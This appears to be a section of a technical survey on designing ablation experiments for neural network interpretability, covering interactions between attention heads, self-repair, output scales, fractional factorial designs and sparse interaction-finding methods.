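Three of the four models have two core neurons, so they allow a 2×2 experiment with the neurons as factors. The outcome is how far the later units shift towards supporting the original verdict. According to the paper's main text, a low dose to both neurons shifts these units by more than the sum of the shifts from dosing each alone. The detailed results support this for Mistral at λ = −1, where each neuron takes its partner's value, and at λ = −3. These doses are low only compared with the rest of the series, which goes down to −7.

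At λ = −7 the interaction in Mistral has the opposite sign. The average shift is 1.52 when both neurons are dosed, less than the 1.97 sum of their separate shifts (1.36 and 0.61). Gemma falls short of the sum even at λ = −1, with a joint shift of 0.43 against 0.34 + 0.13 = 0.47. The paper attributes the excess to the fact that when only one core neuron changes, the other still carries its share of the signal. That would account for Mistral at the lower doses but not for Gemma. The shortfall at extreme doses is plausibly due to the effect levelling off. Testing Mistral at only one dose would therefore have led a researcher to report either synergy or overlap, depending on the dose.

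### Self-repair as standing opposition

The dose study also offers an explanation of self-repair, in which other components appear to compensate for an ablation. Suppose a core neuron adds 10 to the margin and a later unit subtracts 30% of whatever the core adds, leaving a margin of 7. Removing the core's signal takes the margin to 0, a loss of 7, although the core was contributing 10. The loss is 3 smaller than the core's contribution because the later unit stops subtracting 3 when the signal is removed, not because another component has switched on.

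*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this is the general explanation, and that earlier studies observed counterweights working as they normally do. Several of its results support this. Measurements at +½ and −½ generally fell close to the fitted lines, which suggests that the counterweights respond gradually instead of switching on once the signal is gone. The match between the direction a core neuron writes and the direction a later unit reads, computed from the weights alone, predicts which units have steep slopes (rank correlation 0.73). But it predicts the units' effects in the intact model about as well, so it does not isolate the response to ablation. An earlier explanation, that the final normalisation layer rescales everything after an ablation, accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in the three units the paper audited.

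The paper features one of the most prominent counterweight neurons from each model. At λ = 0, where the core no longer favours either verdict, all four fitted lines are still below zero, so these neurons still oppose the right answer, though less than before. Removing the core's signal therefore does not turn them into backups in the everyday sense. They support the right answer only once the experimenter reverses the core's signal, and in Qwen only at doses beyond the partner's value.

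A test of the explanation on the IOI circuit is closer to the original case. The experimenters used the two name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and swapped the two names in the prompt. Ten heads in the circuit, as the paper lists it, come late enough to read from this core. Seven had approximately straight lines with reliable slopes, all negative. The steepest slope by far was −0.886, for the negative name mover L10H7, followed by the backups L11H2 at −0.127 and L10H2 at −0.084. The same two backups changed most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, so the two studies agree on which heads produce most of the backup response.

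The agreement also shows that a component can count as "opposition" while supporting the right answer. L10H2 supports the answer slightly in the intact model and more once the name movers are removed. It counts as a counterweight because its support falls as their signal rises, which makes its slope negative. Head B has the same profile if it contributes 1 at full signal and 5 at none, as in the compensation example, which gives own = 5 and γ = −4. Two measurements always fit a line, so the dose series is needed to distinguish a gradual response from a component that contributes little until the signal drops below some threshold.

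One of the ten heads, L11H10, had a clearly curved response that straightened when the experimenters also set L10H7 to its counterfactual value. The paper infers that L11H10 reads the core largely through L10H7. So the shape of a head's dose response can depend on the state of a third head.

The evidence covers true-or-false verdicts at a single token and the IOI test in GPT-2 small. It provides little information about longer outputs or repair between whole layers. The explanation also does not change the size of the interaction. Whether B responds gradually or suddenly, removing both heads causes a larger loss than the sum of the separate losses, and a researcher who wants to prune the network still has to measure that extra loss.

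### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

The choice of output scale can create an interaction on its own. Suppose ablating either of two heads lowers the logit difference by 2, whether or not the other is ablated. The probabilities below assume that the model chooses only between the two candidate answers.

| Scale | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
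| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.500 | −0.28 |
| Log probability | −0.018 | −0.127 | −0.127 | −0.693 | −0.46 |

In probabilities, the heads look like backups. The first ablation lowers the probability by 0.10 and the second lowers it by 0.38, because the curve from logits to probabilities is nearly flat at 4 and steep near 0. If the intact model started at a logit difference of 0 instead, the same two effects would give probabilities of 0.500 with both heads intact, 0.119 with either one ablated, and 0.018 with both ablated. The interaction would then be +0.28, and the heads would appear to work in series.

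Accuracy is the extreme case, since it depends only on whether the logit difference is above zero. Here are three possible pairs of heads, tested on a single prompt.

| Logit difference (intact, A, B, both) | Interaction in logits | Accuracy | Interaction in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −1 |
| 2, −1, −1, −4 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1 |
| 8, 7, 7, 2 | −4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

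The first two pairs have identical, additive effects in logits, but when measured in accuracy, one looks like a perfect OR gate and the other like a perfect AND gate. In the third row, a strong interaction in logits does not show up in accuracy. Averaging over many prompts smooths the step into a curve, which can still create or hide interactions. The interactions between heads that Butler and colleagues found in multiple-choice accuracy could partly come from this curve.

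A change can raise accuracy while lowering the average logit difference. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked components of GPT-2 small and zeroed the rest. Going from two components to four raised accuracy on factual recall (the share of prompts where the logit difference favors the correct answer) from 70.0% to 75.4%, but lowered the average logit difference from 78.5% to 50.2% of its original value.

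The output scale can also affect the ablation level. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises a loss, so switching to a different loss may change the component's "off" state as well as how the output is measured.

### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Some interactions disappear when the output is measured on a different scale. The four outputs of the redundant heads, 8, 7, 7 and 2, become additive if the researcher replaces each output Y with e^(0.676Y), which makes the gap between 7 and 8 equal to the gap between 2 and 7. More generally, an increasing transformation can make a 2×2 table additive whenever ablating each head changes the output in the same direction whether or not the other is ablated. Nobody has a reason to measure a language model on this exponential scale, but the example shows that the −4 interaction is evidence of redundancy only if logits are the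 right scale.

No increasing transformation of the output scale can remove a crossover interaction. If ablating a component helps in one state and harms in another, every such transformation preserves both directions, so the two effects can never become equal. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit help when the circuit is intact and hurt when it is ablated, so no such transformation of the four totals that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured would make them additive.

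Rescaling the output also cannot remove an interaction in which ablating one component has an effect in only one state of the other, because equal outputs stay equal on any scale. Two heads perfectly in series, with outputs of 8, 2, 2 and 2, therefore interact on every increasing scale. So do A and C in the eight-run table, where ablating A has an effect only if C is intact.

These guarantees apply to a single prompt or to a transformation of the final averages, but they can fail if the researcher transforms each prompt's output before averaging. Suppose an ablation raises the logit difference from 6 to 9 on one prompt and lowers it from 0 to −1 on another. The average logit difference rises by 1, but the average probability falls by 0.11, because the first prompt's probability was already close to 1. A crossover could therefore appear in average logits but not in average probabilities, or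 vice versa. Checking the direction of the effects on each prompt shows whether a crossover is real or comes from the averaging.

### Stating the no-interaction hypothesis

Poelwijk and colleagues advise biologists to define independence before they calculate any interaction. For the binding energy of two proteins, the definition comes from physics, where the effects of independent mutations on the energy add. Most other measurements have no such rule, so the researcher has to justify a scale.

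Logit differences have a similar but weaker justification. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects on the logit difference must add if ablating them changes neither the output of any later component nor the final normalisation factor. A nonzero interaction on this scale therefore means that the ablation changed at least one of these. An interaction in probabilities does not imply such a change, as the additive example shows.

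The appropriate hypothesis of independence depends on the question. Suppose accuracy is 100% in the intact model, 80% without head A, 70% without head B, and 56% without either. If independence means that the losses add, the predicted accuracy without both heads is 50%, so the interaction is +6 percentage points. If it means that each ablation causes errors on an independent random share of the prompts, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and there is no interaction. Someone deciding whether to prune both heads may not need either hypothesis, only the measured accuracy of 56%.

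A usable hypothesis specifies the components, both of their levels, the prompts, the output, and the order of averaging and transforming. For heads A and B, it could read: "Replacing both heads with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names lowers the mean logit difference by the sum of the drops from replacing each one alone." Writing it down before the runs prevents researchers from trying several scales and reporting the one with the most striking interaction. A second scale is still worth reporting as a check, as long as they state which one they chose first.

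## Designing the runs: prompts, precision and fractions of the full design

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Measuring every dividend up to third order would take almost 500,000 runs on each prompt, and the full factorial has 2¹⁴⁴ cells, about 2 × 10⁴³. A study of more than a dozen or so components therefore has to skip most of the possible runs, and the choice of runs determines which effects the experimenter can tell apart. The experimenter also has to decide how to divide compute between ablation patterns and prompts.

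### Prompts as blocks

Agricultural researchers divide a field into blocks of neighbouring plots and apply every treatment within each block, so that soil differences between blocks cancel. In an ablation study, each prompt can serve as a block. Repeating a run on the same prompt adds no information, so the uncertainty in the average comes from which prompts were sampled.

Suppose the intact logit difference has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, and the effect of ablating head A has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average effect is 0.43 if the intact and ablated runs use different sets of 100 prompts, and 0.05 if they use the same 100. The experimenter should therefore compute each contrast within a prompt, then average over prompts.

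Bai and colleagues study the version of this design used for people, which groups similar participants into blocks of 2ᴷ and gives each participant in a block a different combination of treatments. They prove that in large samples this is more precise than splitting the participants into a fixed number of large groups. Ablation studies can be even more precise, because the same prompt can be run in every cell, whereas two participants are never identical.

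The IOI knockouts show how much it helps to compute the interaction within each prompt pair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals over 1,000 prompt pairs for the losses from ablating the circuit (±0.14), the other heads (±0.08) and all 144 heads (±0.15). If these losses had come from three separate samples, the interval for the cross-interaction would be about ±0.22. Computed within pairs, the cross-interaction is −2.52 ± 0.08. Separate samples would need roughly seven times as many prompts to match that precision.

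An interaction can vary a lot between prompts even when the interval for its mean is narrow. With 1,000 pairs, an interval of ±0.08 implies a standard deviation of about 1.3. A count is also useful. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

These intervals treat the prompts as independent. If 1,000 prompts come from ten sentence templates with different names filled in, the effective sample size may be closer to ten. Averaging within each template and then computing the interval over the template averages accounts for this.

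Resample ablation adds another source of variation, the random draw of replacement activations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* recommends using the same draws in all four runs of an interaction. Runs that differ in one component enter the interaction with opposite signs, so the noise they share cancels, while runs that differ in both components have the same sign, so their shared noise adds up. Four pairs of runs differ in one component and two pairs differ in both, so sharing the draws reduces the variance of the estimated interaction if all the covariances between runs are equal and positive. The paper proves the general condition for this reduction and warns that there may be no gain when the condition fails.

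### Four ways to spend the same compute

Fisher claimed that a factorial experiment measures each ingredient as precisely as an experiment of the same size on that ingredient alone, as Walwyn and colleagues recount. He said the same of interactions. The arithmetic is simple if every run has independent noise with variance s². A pairwise dividend adds and subtracts four outputs, so its variance is 4s². The factorial contrast for a pair adds and subtracts all 2ⁿ outputs and divides by 2ⁿ⁻², so its variance is

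2ⁿs²/(2ⁿ⁻²)² = 16s²/2ⁿ.

With five heads, the full factorial design takes 32 runs and estimates each pairwise interaction with a variance of 0.5s², where s² is the variance of a single run. Repeating one pair's four runs eight times would also take 32 runs and give the same precision for that pair. The factorial design is more efficient because it estimates all ten pairwise interactions with this precision. The single and pairwise dividends need 16 different runs, so 32 runs allow each to be done twice, which leaves each pairwise dividend with a variance of 2s².

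The variance of a dividend also doubles with each added component, reaching 32s² for a set of five. According to *SPEX*, this kind of noise amplification made an earlier dividend-based algorithm fail in practice.

The gain shrinks when every prompt goes through every cell, because the noise is then no longer independent. If A and B interact at −6 on one prompt and −2 on another, only adding more prompts can average out the difference; running the same two with more combinations of the other heads will not. The gain returns when each prompt gets its own random ablation pattern, because each new pattern is then run on a new prompt.

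This table compares four ways to use 3,200 runs on five heads, under two assumptions. Prompts differ only in the intact model's logit difference (standard deviation 3) and in the interaction between heads A and B (standard deviation 2), and random patterns ablate each head half the time.

| Design | Prompts | Standard error of the interaction between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 cells on every prompt | 100 | 0.20 |
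| Only the four cells for A and B | 800 | 0.07 |
| One random pattern per prompt | 3,200 | 0.22 |
| One intact run and one random pattern per prompt | 1,600 | 0.10 |

A single random pattern per prompt is imprecise here because differences between the prompts' intact outputs no longer cancel. Running each prompt intact as well and subtracting that output removes these differences. The four-cell design is the most precise for the pair A and B but gives no information about the other nine pairs, while the last design covers all ten.

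The ablation rate p matters for precision too. With N random patterns, the variance of the contrast for a set S is approximately

s²/(N(p(1 − p))^|S|).

A low ablation rate keeps the model closer to normal, but two heads are rarely ablated in the same run. Estimating a pairwise interaction to the same precision takes almost eight times as many runs at a rate of 0.1 as at a rate of 0.5.

### Half of the eight runs

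A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the cells. The eight-run table splits into two halves by whether the number of ablated heads is odd or even.

| Half | Outputs | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | A: 7, B: 7, C: 2, ABC: 2 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Even | none: 8, AB: 2, AC: 2, BC: 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Both | all eight | −1.5 | −1.5 | −4 |

In the odd half, the outputs are 7 and 2 whether A is ablated or intact, so head A appears to do nothing. This happens because the ±1 code for A equals the product of the codes for B and C in all four runs. The same comparison therefore estimates both A's effect and the interaction between B and C, and it gives their sum, which is −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 on Yates's scale.

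This merging is called aliasing. More prompts can't fix it, because the two effects would merge even without noise. An estimate of 0 is especially misleading, since it gives the experimenter no reason to look further.

In the even half, the code for A is always the opposite of that product, so the estimate is the difference, −1.5 − 1.5 = −3. Running both halves separates the two effects. Half the sum of the two estimates is (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5, which is the effect of A. Half their difference is (0 + 3)/2 = +1.5, which is the interaction between B and C. The same calculation for C gives −4 for its main effect and −1 for the interaction between A and B.

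### Resolution and screening designs

A design's resolution describes which effects it merges. At resolution III, as in either half of the eight-run table, main effects merge with pairwise interactions. At resolution IV, main effects merge only with interactions of three or more factors, but pairwise interactions merge with each other. At resolution V, pairwise interactions also merge only with interactions of three or more factors.

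Walwyn and colleagues describe ENACT, a health research experiment that tested six changes to the feedback hospital staff receive from clinical audits. It used 638 participants and 32 of the 64 possible combinations. Main effects were confounded only with five-way interactions, and two-way interactions only with four-way ones, while three-way interactions were confounded with each other. A half fraction suited the experiment's aim, which was to screen out changes that clearly did not work before a larger trial.

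As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a patching study that applies a classical fractional design to the components of a network. The closest case is *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), which ablates four parts of the software around a coding agent, labelled R, S, X and M. It runs eight of the 16 combinations at resolution IV, then adds S + X + M, the combination that the main effects predicted would be best. One reason for using a factorial design was that R and S might help only in combination. But this fraction merges the interaction between R and S with the one between X and M, so the results could show such an effect but not which pair was responsible.

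Even a fractional design needs many runs to estimate all the pairwise interactions among many components, because it needs at least as many runs as the number of effects it estimates separately. For 144 heads, estimating the mean, the main effects and all the pairwise interactions takes at least 10,441 runs, the same number as for the dividends. Using fewer runs requires assuming that most effects are negligible.

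Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman took this approach to its limit in 1946, with designs that estimate the main effects of up to N − 1 factors in N runs, where N is a multiple of four. A 12-run design handles 11 factors, which is exactly the number of name movers (three) and backups (eight) in the IOI circuit. Testing all 144 heads would take 148 runs, only three more than ablating them one at a time, and the noise variance of each estimated effect would be 74 times lower.

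The drawback is that strong interactions distort every estimate. In the 12-run design, each main effect absorbs plus or minus one third of each of the 45 pairwise interactions among the other ten factors. Adding the mirror image of every run, with intact and ablated swapped, removes these contributions. In the eight-run table, for example, the even half is the mirror image of the odd half. A Plackett–Burman design also ablates about half of its factors in most runs, which is tolerable with 11 heads but would probably destroy the model's performance with 144.

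### Backups and the heredity assumption

Screening relies on three assumptions about which effects are likely to be large. Effect sparsity means that only a few effects matter. Effect hierarchy means that low-order effects tend to be larger than high-order ones. Effect heredity means that an interaction is likely to be large only if its members have main effects. Strong heredity requires every member to have a main effect, while weak heredity requires at least one to have one.

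Backup heads violate strong heredity when the main effects come from single ablations. For example, a screen that kept only heads with large single effects would probably discard the backup L10H2 before anyone tested its interactions with the name movers. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), which trains a policy to choose experimental runs, builds strong heredity into its model of the factors in one set of tests. Under such a model, a backup with no main effect could not interact with a name mover.

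Whether heredity holds also depends on the ablation rate. If two heads are perfect backups for each other, the output might be 8 with both on, 8 with either one off, and 2 with both off. Measured from the intact model, each head's single effect is 0 and the interaction is −6, so even weak heredity fails. At an ablation rate of 1/2, each main effect is −3, because each head matters when the other is off. The regression coefficients for the two heads and their interaction are then all −1.5. A screen that ablates many heads at once can therefore find backups that single ablations miss. It works less well for larger groups of backups. If any one of eight heads were enough, each main effect at rate 1/2 would be only −6/2⁷, or about −0.05.

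A screen based on main effects can miss an interaction even at a higher ablation rate. If the output depends only on whether the number of ablated heads in a group is odd or even, every lower-order effect is zero at rate 1/2, so no such screen at that rate would find the group.

### Additive models from random ablations

Most large studies use random ablation patterns instead of a classical fraction. In an early example, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) fitted a separate additive model for each input by repeatedly ablating a fixed fraction of the components, chosen at random, and regressing the output on the components' on/off states. The coefficients then predict the result of any other ablation as a sum.

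| Network | Components | Share ablated | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |

They tested the regressions on new random ablation patterns. For ResNet-50 with 5% of its filters ablated, the regressions' predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up single-ablation effects. The regression measures each filter's effect when about 5% of the others are off, as in the test, while single ablations measure it with all the others intact. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share ablated in the test rose from 10% to 15%.

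Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an additive model is wrong for a network with non-linear interactions, but argue that it still predicts well. It was good enough for some practical edits. In a ResNet-18 trained with a hidden trigger that made it misclassify images, ablating 25 filters chosen with the additive model raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 37% to 84%. But a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to only about 42% of the variance. The remaining variance could come from interactions or from error in estimating 22,720 coefficients from 100,000 runs, and the additive model alone cannot distinguish the two.

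### Finding a few interactions among many

*SPEX* looks for interactions by aliasing them on purpose, and its mathematics applies to attention heads as well as words. It chooses masking patterns that merge the Fourier coefficients into a small number of sums, 256 in the paper's experiments. If only a few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain no more than one of them.

To find out which interaction a large sum contains, *SPEX* repeats the patterns with some switches flipped. Flipping a set of switches reverses the sign of a coefficient if its interaction includes an odd number of them, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. For example, the even half of the eight-run table is the odd half with A's switch flipped in every run. The flip reverses the coefficient for A but not the one for the interaction between B and C, so comparing the two halves separates them.

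Flipping each of n switches in turn would spell out the members of an interaction, but *SPEX* needs fewer flips because it borrows an error-correcting code from digital communications. The code also tolerates some noise. The number of runs is approximately

C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂ n,

where C is the number of independent sets of patterns, 2ᵇ is the number of merged sums in each, and t limits the size of the interactions it can reliably identify. With the paper's settings of C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, this comes to about 25,000 runs for 100 components and 38,000 for 1,000. The number of components hardly matters, as long as few interactions are large and those few are small sets.

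Butler and colleagues cut the number of model runs needed by about a factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. It runs the model on random patterns and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are sums of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. In tests on text and images, about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set.

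A decision tree chooses one switch at a time, so it finds an interaction most easily when some of the interaction's members also have effects on their own. Butler and colleagues checked this condition by taking each large coefficient, removing one member of its set at a time, and counting how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest, which on average was more than 80% of the time. They call this pattern hierarchical, though it is closer to what experimental designers call heredity. They measured it for words and image patches, so it is not direct evidence about attention heads.

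The method fails when heredity does not hold. Butler and colleagues built a synthetic function from ten random five-way interactions with no lower-order terms, and the trees predicted it poorly. A tree has no basis for choosing its first split, because no single switch changes the average output. *SPEX* does not depend on heredity, so its extra runs provide some protection against this kind of failure.

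### The Llama-3.1-8B head experiment

In their pruning experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Butler and colleagues used three blocks of 96 heads, in layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. For each block, they ran 5,000 random patterns, with each head off about half the time, and measured accuracy on 120 of the history questions. Each run took about 1.7 seconds on one graphics processor, so a block took around two and a half hours.

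At every level of pruning, *ProxySPEX* beat both the lasso (a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, used here without interactions) and the best of 5,000 random sets on the remaining 111 questions. With so few questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so a lead of a few points at any one level means little. The consistency of the lead across blocks and levels is better evidence.

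Butler and colleagues used spectral energy, the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, to measure how interactions grow with depth. They divided it among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Part of the within-layer share could come from the intervention, because after zeroing some heads in a layer, the researchers scaled up the layer's combined output to compensate. For example, if a layer has two heads that each add 1 to the output, the output is 2 with both intact. With one ablated, the other is doubled and the output is still 2. With both ablated, it is 0. The interaction is 0 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −2, so the heads look like perfect backups although their contributions simply add. The researchers applied the same scaling to every block, so it does not readily explain the increase with depth, but repeating the experiment without it would show how much of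 the interaction comes from the network rather than the scaling.

### Fewer runs, no interactions

The most direct successor treats interactions as noise. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that only a few heads matter for a given skill and that their effects approximately add. They ablate random sets of heads and fit a lasso to the resulting accuracies. This table shows how much accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed in Llama-3.1-8B after they ablated the five heads that each method ranked highest.

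| Search method | Runs | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablations, repeated after each choice | 5,120 | −55.4 |
| Single ablations, once per head | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Random patterns | 200 | −39.5 |
| Balanced random patterns | 100 | −48.4 |

The balanced version ablates every head about equally often, which makes the estimates more stable. Its −48.4 is a good result even for this method, which averaged −40.6 over three random seeds with 100 runs and −52.4 with 300. Accuracy on general benchmarks fell by only a point or two.

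So few runs are enough because the skill is concentrated. Two heads, L15H13 and L16H21, account for a drop of 35 points by themselves. The ranking of the heads below them is unreliable. With 300 runs, the method recovered on average only 53% of the top five heads found by single ablations, and 27% of the top ten. Interactions may explain some of the disagreement, because the two methods measure effects with the model in different states, but Bair and colleagues attribute it to the lower-ranked heads having little effect.

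Their comparison with *ProxySPEX* is inconclusive. The lasso with 300 runs over all 1,024 heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.1 points, and *ProxySPEX* with 500 runs over layers 14–16 lowered it by 41.9. *ProxySPEX* had a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues used per block, but it searched only three layers, which include both dominant heads. Interactions may also hardly matter for finding five heads to remove, whereas they matter much more for choosing what to keep after heavy pruning, as Butler and colleagues did.

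Bair and colleagues also found a few heads that nearly every skill depends on. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating either L1H29 or L1H31 lowers math accuracy by about 81 points. At an ablation rate of 1/2, three-quarters of random patterns would ablate at least one of the two, and we would learn little about any other head from those runs. Keeping such heads intact in every run makes the experiment far more informative about the others.

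*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) comes closest to combining a screen with a full factorial. In three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Quirke ranked heads by how selectively ablating each one damaged one type of task. As a check, Quirke also ablated random sets of heads, first using 256 patterns with 32 heads off, then 1,024 with only eight off to limit general damage. Quirke then ran every combination of the top five heads for each task.

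In the combined ablations, one head dominated arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, while questions about digits in Llama-3-8B depended on all five heads. The random patterns recovered the leading head in both cases but not every head in the top-five sets. Because those sets came from single ablations, they could have excluded a backup head with a small effect in the intact model before the factorial stage.

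### A procedure for ablation studies

These results suggest the following sequence. The individual steps have support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on a language model.

1. Group the components. Start with heads that share a known role, or with whole layers, and split a group only if it matters. Keep intact any component whose removal breaks the model on unrelated tasks.

2. Choose the levels, the output scale and the ablation rate, and write down the no-interaction hypothesis. Huang recommends a continuous measure that is not already near its floor or ceiling. A few pilot runs will show how high the rate can go before most patterns bring the output down to its floor.

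3. Divide the prompts into one set for screening, one for estimation and one for testing. Choosing the largest effects and estimating them on the same prompts exaggerates them, which is one reason Huang asks for data that played no part in selecting the heads.

4. Screen with random patterns, each paired with an intact run on the same prompt. Ablate every component about equally often, but let the number ablated vary from run to run, so that the assignments stay nearly independent. Repeat the analysis on different halves of the screening prompts. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition on finding circuits, filtering out components with unstable contributions was among the most effective techniques. The filter should look for instability between samples of prompts, because a backup's effect is supposed to change between ablation states.

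5. Screen again with the leading components off. If the first screen selects six of 144 heads, this takes 139 runs per prompt: one with the six ablated, and one more for each of the other 138. This is the step that finds heads like L10H2.

6. Resolve aliases. When two effects could explain the same result, run the mirror image of the design, or the four cells for each suspected pair.

7. Run the full factorial on the components that remain. Eight components have 256 cells, so 200 prompts take 51,200 runs. All the single and pairwise dividends for 144 heads would take about 2.1 million on the same prompts. Report each contrast with its interval and its spread over prompts, and include the effects in the intact model, which are available from the same runs.

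8. Correct for multiple comparisons. Eight components have 255 main effects and interactions, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about 13 even if none were real. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/m, and accepts it and every smaller one. Under standard conditions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5% or less. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which includes head ablations in a model of gene activity, applied it to 95 tests and kept 63. With 1,000 prompts, even a trivial interaction can pass, so it is worth setting a minimum size in logits as well.

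9. Predict the outputs of new combinations before running them. A full factorial leaves no unseen combinations of its own components, so the test has to use new prompts and ablate a few of the other heads at random. Compare the errors with those of an additive model fitted to the same data. If the interactions do not improve the predictions, they may be real but specific to the conditions of the original runs. If both models predict badly, the screen has probably missed a component that matters.
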